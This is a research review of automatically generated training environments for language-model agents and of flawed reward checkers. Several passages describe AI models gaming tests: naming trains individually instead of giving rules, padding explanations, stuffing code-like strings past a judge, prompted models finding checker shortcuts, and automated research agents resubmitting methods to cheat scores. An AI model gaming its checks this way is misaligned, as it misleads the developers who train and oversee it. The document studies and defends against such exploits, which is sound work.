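Wu and colleagues compared Envs-FORGE with three fixed ways of prompting a model to write tasks. Few-shot prompting is meant to produce a close variant, Self-Instruct a related task, and Evol-Instruct a deeper or broader one. Each method produced 100 verified environments, which they used to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model with GRPO. The first two benchmarks in the table consist of terminal tasks.

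| Method | Tokens used (millions) | tb-core | tb-2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 40.0% | 23.0% | 73.4% |
| Few-shot | 2.44 | 43.2% | 24.1% | 74.6% |
| Self-Instruct | 2.27 | 45.6% | 27.3% | 75.2% |
| Evol-Instruct | 2.52 | 46.8% | 25.6% | 75.8% |
| Envs-FORGE | 2.88 | 49.2% | 29.4% | 77.1% |

Envs-FORGE did best on all three benchmarks, beating the best fixed method by 2.4, 2.1 and 1.3 points, but much of the gain came from training on any 100 verified tasks. Evol-Instruct, which doesn't use the solver's results, improved the tb-core score by 6.8 points, compared with 9.2 for Envs-FORGE. The paper gives no error bars. It also doesn't test the same system with rewrites chosen at random, which would show how much the pass rates contribute.

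### Yields, costs and remaining defects

The three systems' yields are not directly comparable because each paper counts something different. The costs per task are calculated from the published figures and exclude training.

| System | Yield | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Verified websites | 94.8% of tasks have a working route, up from 48.6% | About 8,500 tokens for checking and repair |
| Agent World Model | 86% to 88.5% of tasks not blocked, according to two language models | About 6 cents |
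| Envs-FORGE | 100 tasks accepted after 291 attempts | About 28,800 tokens |

Two of the token counts are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report 116,400 tokens per website, which would come to 58 million for 500 sites, but they give a total of about 18 million. Envs-FORGE's prompt and completion tokens add up to 2.48 million, not the published total of 2.88 million.

A working task may still be useless for training. *LEGO-RL* (2026) started with 36,884 coding tasks, of which 21,681 (59%) passed its validity checks. Only 2,699 (7% of the original tasks) were also suitably difficult, meaning that the solver passed them in one to three of four attempts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering several million bought and generated tasks down to nearly one million.

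Automatic checks are good at finding crashes, missing pages and invalid database fields. Searching for a working route or running a reference solution also finds many impossible tasks. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which generates tasks for models that operate computers, adds a check that the untouched starting state scores 0. This catches a checker that gives full marks for doing nothing, which Envs-FORGE's requirement for a passing reference solution would miss.

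These checks are much worse at finding mismatches between what a task asks for and what it rewards. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), some generated programs were meant to reward a simulated four-legged robot for moving in a fixed direction, but could measure its speed relative to its own body instead. After the robot turned, the reward no longer matched its progress. The programs ran, but they didn't provide a task the robot could reliably learn.

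Tests can also be too strict. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) found generated tasks that rejected correct work because the reference answer was wrong or the tests required one particular implementation. A reference solution written to fit those tests would pass, so running it wouldn't reveal the problem. A failure-driven system would record the solver's correct attempts as failures and generate more practice from them. The same paper found tasks that accepted wrong work. The developers of Beam removed some tasks only after seeing new reward hacks during training.

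## What happens when a model trains against a flawed checker

A checker that accepts some wrong work harms training only if the solver produces that work and the update then reinforces it. Recent experiments suggest that this happens readily when one habit fools the checker on every task. When the checker instead accepts a different wrong answer on each task, the one careful test so far found almost no harm, though it covered only small models and short training runs.

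### Listing answers instead of finding a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) used puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and gives each train's direction, east or west. The solver has to write a short logical rule that explains the directions. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, one correct rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

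A correct rule can take many forms, so the usual checker applies the rule to the listed trains and tests whether every direction is right, instead of comparing the rule with a reference answer. The answer "train 0 goes east" also passes, although it states no general rule that could predict the direction of a new train.

Helff and colleagues built a stricter checker that gives every train and car a new name but leaves colours and other properties unchanged. A rule about red cars still works on the renamed puzzle, but "Train 0 goes east" fails because no train has that name any more. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the ordinary check and fails the stricter one. Renaming would still miss an answer that lists all the properties of each eastbound train, though that is hardly a general rule either.

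Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained for about 500 steps, one against each checker. With the ordinary checker, the solver's scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. Each checker had only one run, on one kind of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the checker, so the flaw very probably caused the shortcuts.

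Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to finished models. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, shows what the ordinary checker would have reported.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest 250 puzzles solved | The same, counting shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% | 30% |
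| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% | 77% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 2% | 2% |

GPT-5 nano solved almost none of the hardest puzzles, but the ordinary checker would have ranked it well above GPT-5 on them. Shortcuts became more common as puzzles got harder, and GPT-5 mini took more of them when it had more compute for reasoning.

The paper attributes shortcuts to reinforcement learning with automatic scores, because eight models that it classes as trained without this method took none. That evidence is suggestive at best, since the classification of OpenAI's models is a presumption, two Olmo models trained with the method also took no shortcuts, and nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts came from GPT-5 nano. A better comparison is between Olmo 3 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B, which had the same set-up but more reinforcement learning. The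 number of shortcuts rose from 0 to 13, a small increase in the expected direction.

### Misleading a language model judge

Ordinary code checks the train puzzles. Many generated environments also need a language model to judge free text, such as the wording of an email. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built a simulated phone with apps such as messages, shopping and a calendar. Their checker checks every action that changes something against a list of correct actions. It requires exact matches for details such as the identity of an email, and uses a language model to judge the text.

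When Froger and colleagues used this checker as the reward in training, the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks, where the only action to judge is the final message to the user. The agent filled that message with strings that looked like increasingly complex code, and the checker began to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on the style of the text to every task stopped the exploit. They give no figures for how often it had worked.

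They also measured the checker on 450 attempts that people had labelled. Of the attempts the full checker accepted, 99% were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model judge alone. This is a good reason to use exact checks wherever possible. But 99% accuracy on a fixed sample doesn't guarantee the same accuracy in training, because the solver's attempts keep changing and the update favours whichever ones the checker accepts.

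### Seven kinds of flaw

Experiments like these usually can't measure how far the reward has drifted from the true score, because nobody knows the true score of every attempt. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) presents a setting in which software can calculate that score. A simulated access policy allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any previous violations. The solver explains each decision by naming the features that led to it. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true score rises when the solver names those features and falls when it names others.

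A 4-billion-parameter solver trained for 150 steps against each of several checkers, while the exact checker also scored every attempt. The solver's true score before this training was 0.73. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Checker used in training | What the checker gets wrong | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.67, 0.64 |
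| Recall | Ignores irrelevant features in the answer | 0.69 |
| Outcome only | Looks only at "allow" or "block" | 0.71 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.82 |
| Noise, 15% | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one of the rules | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language model judge | Relies on a model to read the explanation | 0.87 |

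The solver exploited the sufficiency and recall checkers by padding its explanations with extra features. An explanation that names every feature always includes enough to settle the decision. In the two sufficiency runs, the average number of features named rose from between five and six to 7.5 and 8.6. One explanation from late in training named eight features when three had decided the case. On held-out cases, the sufficiency checker gave the solver from the first run a score of 0.94, but the solver's true score was 0.67.

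The outcome-only checker did harm in a different way. The solver already stated the right decision almost every time, so the attempts in a group all got the same score, and the solver learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Random noise did about as much damage as the sufficiency flaw when the checker misread each of ten features 15% of the time, which corrupts about 80% of attempts. The noisy checker's scores fell during training, which would have warned a developer that something was wrong, while the sufficiency checker's scores approached the maximum.

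The outdated policy and the judge did little or no harm because they mostly still ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO depends on comparisons within a group. Arunkumar and colleagues measured this before training by showing each checker pairs of explanations and counting how often it preferred the worse one. The sufficiency checker preferred the worse one 21% of the time, and the outcome-only checker did no better than chance. At the same rate of wrong preferences, checkers that score too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that score too harshly (interval 1.7 to 7.3).

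The size of the damage did not replicate. In the original runs, the solver scored 0.218 points lower when trained with the sufficiency checker than with the exact one. In ten further comparisons, which used different software and in some cases a second model, the drop ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 points. The solver scored lower in all ten, and by more than two standard errors in seven. This is fairly good evidence that models learn to exploit generous checkers, but nobody can yet predict how much a given flaw will lower the score.

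### Scattered errors in a real test suite

The flaws in that experiment were planted. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied naturally occurring errors in MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A project that followed MBPP added around 105 tests per exercise, and some programs that pass the original tests fail the added ones.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 of these exercises. Five runs used the original tests as the reward and five used the extra tests, with everything else the same. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analysis before seeing the results.

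After 400 steps, the runs with the stricter reward led by 0.20 percentage points on 292 held-out exercises, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The margin for a harmful gap, set in the plan, was 1.5 points. The extra tests were also used to score the held-out exercises, which if anything favoured the solvers trained against such tests.

False positives were not rare in this experiment. The runs with the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward in training. The paper reports false positives as about 15% of rewarded attempts in one place and 8.82% in another. Zhang classified all 2,821 false positives under written rules and found that about 48% were actually wrong programs. The others included acceptable programs that the extra tests wrongly rejected.

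The solver did not learn to write more wrong programs that pass the tests. Their share of the rewarded attempts stayed level from the first steps. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so the solver was being rewarded for mistakes it already made. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth either, though for one of them the measurement could easily have missed a moderate rise.

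The results here probably differ from those of the other experiments because no general habit works across the exercises. A wrong program that happens to pass three tests on one exercise rarely helps with the next, but in the other experiments, naming trains one by one or citing every feature works on every task. Other research is consistent with this explanation. Zhang reports that Plesner and colleagues found that training tolerates random errors in up to 15% of scores, whereas Egashira and colleagues put consistent false positives into arithmetic checkers and saw results ranging from a lower plateau to collapse. The pattern of errors, not their overall rate, predicted the damage.

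That matters for generated checkers because a language model that writes hundreds of them may leave the same gap in many, making the errors consistent rather than scattered. TRACE's pseudocode has such a gap, since its checker accepts the required information anywhere in the solver's messages. A solver that learned to recite everything it found would earn the reward on every information request. Zhang's null result comes from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short exercises, so it is weak reassurance about larger models on long tasks.

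### Searching for exploits before training

Developers can look for gaps in a checker before training a model against it. Zhang tried a method that takes little compute: draw 16 attempts per exercise from the untrained model and calculate how many of those that pass the original tests fail a second, stricter set. This figure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training. However, a newly generated environment won't have the stricter tests that the method requires.

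Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, prompted Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to find shortcuts that would pass a task's checker without completing the task. The models couldn't see the checker's code. They attempted 1,860 tasks from five collections in which a model works by typing commands in a terminal, and succeeded on 409, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they succeeded on 47 of 89 tasks.

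Because the models were following instructions, these figures measure how many checkers can be exploited, not how often a model would exploit them unprompted. A language model labeled which successes were exploits. People reviewed its labels for the first 49 affected environments and found no mistakes.

Of the 409 exploitable tasks, 238 came from SETA, an automatically built collection. Many of the flaws arise because the checker looks for traces of the work rather than its effect. One checker searched a settings file for a required phrase and accepted it even in a comment, which the computer ignores. Another tested whether two files were identical, but not whether they were separate copies. A single task could have several independent gaps, so closing one often left others open.

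### Repairing checkers automatically

The same paper describes a repair process that starts by separating the checker from the solver. The checker runs in its own isolated space and receives only a list of specified output files, so the solver can't alter the tests. The process then repeats up to 15 times:

1. Attack. A model that can read the checker's code tries to earn the reward without doing the task.
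2. Repair. If the attack works, another model call proposes a change to the checker, to the solver's workspace or to the list of files that the checker receives.
3. Validate. A reviewer makes sure that the change doesn't weaken the tests or alter the task. Known good solutions must still pass, and a fresh solver must be able to complete the task.

Zeng and colleagues used a relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to repair the terminal tasks, then tested the repaired tasks with stronger attackers. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

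| Tasks and type of attempt | Original | Separated only | Fully repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench: honest | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Terminal-Bench: attack | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench: attack with sight of the checker's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| SETA: honest | 95.3% | 96.3% | 90.3% |
| SETA: attack | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
| SETA: attack with sight of the checker's code | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |

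Separation alone stopped many ordinary attacks, and repair stopped more. But an attacker that could read the repaired code still succeeded most of the time. The automatically generated SETA tasks remained more exploitable than the Terminal-Bench ones.

Repair can also make a checker too strict. On SETA, honest success fell by 5 points for Claude Opus 5 and by 8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The validation step prevented much worse losses. Without it, honest success on Terminal-Bench dropped to 71.2%, because many repairs blocked legitimate solutions along with the exploits.

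Zeng and colleagues did not train a solver on the repaired tasks. A solver in training usually can't read the checker's code, so its situation is closer to the ordinary attack. But it makes thousands of attempts and gets a score for each, which can reveal a lot about how the checker works.

### Planting exploits to measure a model's tendency

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tests the model rather than auditing the checker. It plants known exploits in text games such as Wordle and Battleship. The model can browse a simulated file system, which might contain the puzzle's answer, game code with a bug, or an opponent's instructions. Software records any use of these, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

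Twelve finished models each played series of three games. Averaged over the four types of exploit, models used an exploit in 17% of series, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. How often a model used one type did little to predict how often it used another. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened a hidden answer file but exploited a planted bug in 28% of series.

In separate experiments with five models, the exploit rate generally rose with the difficulty of the game, as it had with the train puzzles. Explicitly forbidding exploits lowered the rate but did not eliminate them. In series of ten Wordle games, a model that had used the exploit once almost always used it again.

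These tests detect only planted exploits, and they count opening a hidden file as an exploit even if the model was just exploring. Roth and colleagues also didn't train any models. Still, a developer could run such a test on successive versions of a solver to see whether training on generated tasks makes it more likely to take shortcuts.

### Spread to other behaviour

Learning to exploit checkers could also change how a model behaves on other tasks. Zhang cites a November 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic that a model which learns reward hacking can become broadly misaligned, acting against its developers' intentions in other situations. According to Zhang, this depends on the behaviour being a form of cheating. The wrong programs in MBPP mostly look like honest attempts, so they may not carry the same risk, though Zhang's experiment didn't test for broad misalignment.

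The most relevant remedy for generated tasks is to prevent the exploit from earning a reward. Zeng and colleagues, citing an August 2026 Anthropic post, write that exploitable environments contribute disproportionately to misalignment. If so, a few bad checkers in a large generated collection could cause more misalignment than their share of the training suggests.

### Checker errors that steer new tasks

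In ordinary training, a checker's mistake affects the attempts at one task. In a failure-driven loop, it also affects which tasks are generated next. A false positive hides a real weakness, while a false negative, like a broken task, makes the model appear to have a weakness it doesn't have.

Suppose a solver fails 40% of exchanges and 20% of refunds in the online shop, and the system divides new tasks between the two by failure rate, as SwS does. The exchange checker accepts half of the failed exchanges, and the refund checker rejects a quarter of the correct refunds.

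| | Exchanges | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 40% | 20% |
| Measured failure rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share of new tasks with accurate checkers | 67% | 33% |
| Share of new tasks with these checkers | 33% | 67% |

The system would write most of its tasks for the skill that needs less practice. If the solver then learned to exploit the exchange checker more often, the measured failure rate for exchanges would fall further, and the system would write even fewer exchange tasks.

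Difficulty filters could make this worse. If a solver can't do a task and the checker is sound, the task's pass rate is zero and the filter drops it. If the checker wrongly passes a quarter of the solver's attempts, the task seems suitably difficult for training and the filter keeps it. Among the hardest tasks, the filter is therefore more likely to keep those with flawed checkers. GRPO also reinforces a false positive especially strongly when it is the only success in its group.

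This is an inference from how the loop works, not a measured result, but some of Zhang's figures fit it. On exercises where every pass by the untrained model was a false positive, 77% of the groups contained both passes and failures, so a filter that keeps mixed groups would have kept them. Only 15% of those mixed groups included a program that also passed the extra tests, compared with 99% on exercises with no detected false positives. Zhang also cites a case where a judge in a self-improving agent system passed too many failed attempts, which silently disabled a later step that selected material while overall scores stayed flat.

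### Signs of exploitation

The clearest sign that a model is exploiting a flawed checker is a training reward that keeps rising while the score on a held-out test with a different checker stays flat or falls. A flat test score can also result from narrow learning, so somebody has to read a sample of the attempts the training checker accepted to tell the two apart.

An overall test score can hide an exploit too. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their trained solvers on real access policies not used in training. The solver that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest combined score, 0.779, because the scoring formula favored long lists of features. But its precision, the share of named features that mattered, was tied for the lowest. Tracking simple quantities such as the number of features named would have exposed the padding, which was already visible in the first third of training.

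Disagreement with a second, independent checker is another sign that a model is learning to exploit the first, though the change in the disagreement rate during training matters more than the rate itself. In Zhang's runs, the original and extra tests disagreed about as often at the end as at the start, which is consistent with old mistakes that training hadn't corrected. In the train puzzles, the two checkers began to diverge halfway through training and disagreed more often as the solver learned the shortcut. Individual disagreements still need review because the second checker may be wrong, as it often was in Zhang's data.

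A language model is less reliable as a second checker when the solver is strong. In an exploratory test, Zhang asked two large models to tell correct programs from false positives. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked a correct program above a false positive 89% of the time when a 1.5-billion-parameter model had written them, but only 62% of the time when it had written them itself. For MiMo-v2.5-Pro, the figures were 79% and 64%. Each model did about as badly on the other's programs as on its own, so the more likely problem is that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to see. For a system like EvoEnv, in which one model writes, reviews and solves the tasks, a check that runs code the model did not write would be more informative than another review.

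## What people still have to supply

Every system described so far depends on decisions that people made before the software generated its first task. The table lists these decisions for seven systems. "People" includes the developers of any benchmark or simulator that a system reuses. Agent World Model doesn't respond to failures, but it generates more of the environment than most of the others.

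| System | Target | Tools and rules | Checker | Thresholds | Other models used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | People chose the puzzle; the solver sets the mix of maps | People | People | People | None |
| WEDGE | People chose object search; a model proposes weaknesses | People | People | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| SwS | People chose the maths problems; a pass-rate rule finds weaknesses | People set the answer format | People wrote the comparison; a model supplies the answers | People | Larger models to write and rate problems, and a reasoning model to answer them |
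| TRACE | People chose the benchmark; a model names missing skills | People wrote the originals; a coding agent rebuilds them | Coding agent | People | A labelling model and a coding agent |
| SENTINEL | People chose the shop and listed 12 kinds of failure; a model finds patterns | People | People, with four hand-set penalties | People | A language model to diagnose failures and write tasks |
| EvoEnv | People chose ten seed environments; the solver's own model invents the rest | The same model | The same model | People | A fixed model to measure similarity |
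| Agent World Model | People listed 100 websites; GPT-5 invents the applications | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | People | GPT-5 |

People set the thresholds in all seven systems, and numbers such as TRACE's 10% minimum for coverage partly decide what counts as a weakness.

The systems differ most in who writes the checker. People wrote all eight rules for the grid world. In one EvoEnv run, the model wrote 840 accepted environments, each with its own checker. People wrote the five mechanical tests that every environment had to pass, so they were defining what made a checker acceptable rather than what made an answer correct.

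SENTINEL also needed human attention during training. Its list of 12 failure types probably makes the diagnoses more consistent, but it also steers them towards problems that people already know about. The researchers based its penalties on bad behaviour they noticed in one solver, so training a different solver or using a different shop might require new penalties.

Agent World Model required some important design decisions from people as well as the 100 names, although Wang and colleagues describe human participation beyond the names as minimal. They had GPT-5 assume that the user was already logged in and avoid tasks that depend on clicking through pages. A solver trained on the 10,000 tasks therefore gets no practice in recovering from a failed login.

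People also supplied the final tests, either by writing the benchmark or by building the program that generated the test tasks. Results on these tests are the main evidence that models learned anything useful from practicing on machine-written tasks.

### Who builds environments for AI companies

Academic papers describe their methods in some detail, but much of the work on training environments takes place inside companies. In their interviews from early 2026, Barber and Denain found four main kinds of supplier:

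- start-ups that specialise in environments
- older data companies, such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data
- the AI companies' own teams, which can keep their training priorities secret and avoid a supplier's profit margin
- software companies, which know their own products best

Evidence for the last group is indirect. Anthropic partners with Benchling on biology software, and OpenAI partners with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Barber and Denain think such partners often help build environments or tasks, but don't know the details.

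Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. The research company SemiAnalysis put the price of an ordinary website replica at about $20,000. A single complex programming task can also cost $20,000, though this is rare. Two founders independently said exclusive rights make a deal four to five times as expensive.

According to The Information, Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year after September 2025. That is small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026.

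Some of this work was already automatic. Software usually grades the attempts, and suppliers use language models to write replicas of websites. One researcher complained that this produces many buggy and useless environments. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also found defects in their 500 machine-written websites.

Reward hacking is difficult to prevent because a checker rarely works the first time, and one founder said that fixing it takes many rounds. For this work, interviewees valued knowledge of the subject, skill at prompting and a sense of how people use the product more than expertise in machine learning.

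Quality control is the other main difficulty. One founder said experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage, and called maintaining quality at scale the industry's main bottleneck. Buyers also need to check that contractors aren't using a language model to do the work. Otherwise they may pay expert rates for a machine-written task that no expert has checked.

This was still a problem in September 2026. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several of the thousands of contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Working conditions may also make careful checking harder. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over.

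### Expert work in late 2026

Companies were still selling expert-written tasks in late 2026. Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, advertises environments and datasets "built by experts". It says that it designs each one around a specific, measurable weakness and selects tasks that the best models still fail. This is failure-driven generation in which people do much of the writing, though the description comes from a sales page that gives no evidence of how well the training works.

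The catalogue includes tasks in which a model must notice missing information and ask about it before acting. Other tasks require 50 to 100 tool calls. Scoring in Tau 3, a customer-service collection, covers the steps a model takes as well as the final outcome. Such a checker could catch the skipped confirmation that the original τ-bench checker misses.

Suppliers also hire professionals to build fictional workplaces. In December 2026 the radio station WOWO summarised a report by The Atlantic on Cirrus Sleep, a pillow manufacturer invented by Turing. The company has financial records, performance reviews, emails and office gossip. Former lawyers, bankers and consultants build similar settings for other professions. One is built around a lawsuit over a death in an assisted-living facility and has more than 100 invented documents.

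Investors expect demand to continue. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, October 2026) describes a start-up that builds simulated jobs for AI agents. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) describes other start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models.

Some suppliers use records of real work instead. Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*, citing Forbes, reports that failed start-ups sell their old messages, emails and code to companies that build simulated workplaces. One intermediary, SimpleClosure, said it had processed nearly 100 deals in a year. The employees who wrote those messages supplied realistic office details without intending to, and privacy experts doubt that sellers can reliably remove information that identifies them.

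### Automatic pipelines at AI companies

AI companies also report generating tasks on a large scale with little human writing. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its own model, describes an agent that built 1,827 environments for general tool use. The agent creates an environment and its tools, then writes a task, a solution and a checking function. It then makes the task harder in steps, updating the solution and checking function to match. This process doesn't require a diagnosis of why a solver fails.

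DeepSeek built its programming environments from bugs that programmers had already found and fixed, and it automated the work of turning them into tasks. Its software searched millions of pairs of problem reports and proposed fixes on GitHub, and an agent set up the programs so that they would run. This produced tens of thousands of environments in languages including Python, Java and C++.

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar conversion and a second method that needs less human material. In the second, software inserts a bug into an existing program and writes a matching problem report. Because the change is known, the software can create many tasks from one working program. Someone still has to write the original program, and inserted bugs may differ from the mistakes programmers make.

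*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) provides the clearest industrial example of failure-driven generation. DeepSeek's employees submit cases in which the model failed or gave a poor result. A pipeline uses these cases to generate new environments based on real work, with software doing much of the writing. Unlike SENTINEL's controller, an employee can also report a result that passed every test but was useless.

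For programming tasks, an agent first rejects projects that can't run in an isolated container or whose results software can't verify. For the remaining projects, it chooses a starting point, designs several possible changes, and lists what the tests should examine. By its own account, DeepSeek continuously monitors the quality of the tasks.

*Micius-Flash* (2026) has experts review realistic work scenarios from the semiconductor industry. A pipeline then turns these scenarios into environments and multi-step tasks. The developers also used the pipeline for game development and report good results.

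It is hard to measure how much human work remains in these pipelines. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that reports on five leading model families, including Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, present synthetic data as the core of their reinforcement learning for agents. None of the five released its synthetic data or described its procedure in detail. A company could therefore report thousands of generated environments without saying how many hours its staff spent writing prompts, inspecting tasks or removing faulty ones.

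### NVIDIA's star-counting environment

In July 2026 NVIDIA described a coding agent, Codex running GPT-5.5, that built a training environment and then used it to improve a small model. A person asked for an environment that teaches a model to count stars of different colours in an image, and told the agent to use an existing environment as a reference. The environment's program draws the images, so it has the correct count for each colour.

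The person then gave the agent five hours to train Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a 2-billion-parameter model that can read images. NVIDIA reports that the model's accuracy rose from 25.0% to 96.9%. The prompt specified supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from correct examples, so the gain didn't come from reinforcement learning.

The figures come from NVIDIA, which was promoting its own training software. Both measure accuracy on the star-counting task, not whether the model became better at counting cars in a photograph, or even squares in a similar drawing. The example does show that an agent can do much of the engineering, including installing software, fixing errors and running the training.

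A person chose the skill, the reference environment, the training method and the time limit. NVIDIA had also written three sets of instructions, which covered the computing set-up, record-keeping and how to run experiments. The agent measured the model's initial accuracy only after building the environment, so the choice of skill didn't come from a diagnosis of the model's failures.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

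In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a larger share of the work. The agents tried to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and separate software scored the result. The agents could see each other's results and build on them.

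The agents generated training data, but rarely reinforcement learning tasks. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 56% used supervised fine-tuning and 28% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two responses. Reinforcement learning was rare because the computing budget was small.

One method trains a model to resist social pressure. A program asks the model a question, then adds a message in which the user disputes the answer. The same model writes one reply that keeps to the answer and another that gives in, and training makes the first more likely. The method targets a known failure, but no checker scores new attempts during training.

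People had fixed much of the experiment beforehand:

- They chose the ten failures and defined each as a specific behaviour.
- They chose three to five benchmarks for each failure, plus a hidden one, and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting a benchmark.
- They designed a score that falls to zero if a method fails to improve any one of the visible benchmarks.
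- They set the computing budget and banned the use of benchmark data or a stronger model's answers.
- They added tests of general ability to reject methods that damaged the model.

The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. For seven of the failures, the researchers collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so the comparison is better evidence that easy repetition helps than that agents have better ideas.

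Other experiments show how much the results depended on human choices. When agents working on the problem of hidden malicious instructions saw only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on another. The agents had optimised what they were asked to, but the improvement didn't carry over to similar tests.

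A larger experiment tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring version reached 48.02, but the software rejected it because it failed a test for refusing too many harmless requests. The best accepted version scored 21.61. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed the refusal test. The researchers had added this test in advance because refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe. Without the test, the agents would have chosen a less useful model.

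Some of the auditing was also automatic. A Claude monitor checked each program for broken rules before training, and another system later searched the agents' records for cheating. The second system confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The researchers acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

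A separate experiment is closer to failure-driven generation because the agent could change only the training data. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared about 2,400 examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After training on them, the early version scored 65% on the researchers' alignment measure, while the released model scored 72%. The agent used the same type of audit to choose among more than 50 attempts, so the result may overstate the improvement in other situations.

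### Whether the human share will keep shrinking

One view is that people are moving from writing tasks to specifying and auditing them, and that even this work will keep shrinking. EvoEnv's ten seeds, Agent World Model's 100 names and DeepSeek's use of employee reports support the first part. The Anthropic study supports the second, since agents did some of the auditing. Its researchers also propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a full test. If the tool worked, people would need to do less of the work that the study required.

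Automation is also cheaper. A task from a supplier costs hundreds of dollars or more, while Agent World Model generates tasks for a few cents each, though some of them are faulty. Mechanize estimates that training uses $2,400 of computing per task, so if 14% of the tasks are impossible, an average of $336 per task is wasted. A reliable human review costing $200 per task would therefore save money. Cheap automatic filters could remove many of the same tasks, so human review is most likely to be worth its cost for faults that those filters miss.

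The opposing view is that people will still have to judge success in work that has no computable answer. A program can compare two databases, but it can't calculate whether a legal argument is persuasive or a design suits a client. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that even in programming, many solutions pass the tests but some are better designed than others. DeepSeek's pipeline selects projects that software can verify, and the Anthropic agents needed benchmarks to work towards, so their successes are weak evidence about tasks without an automatic score.

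The market for expert-written tasks is weaker evidence for this view. Buyers still find human work worth paying for, but suppliers have an interest in describing it as essential. Spending on experts can also rise while people do less of the work on each task, because companies may be producing more tasks. Language models already judge free text in some environments, though often less reliably than exact checks.

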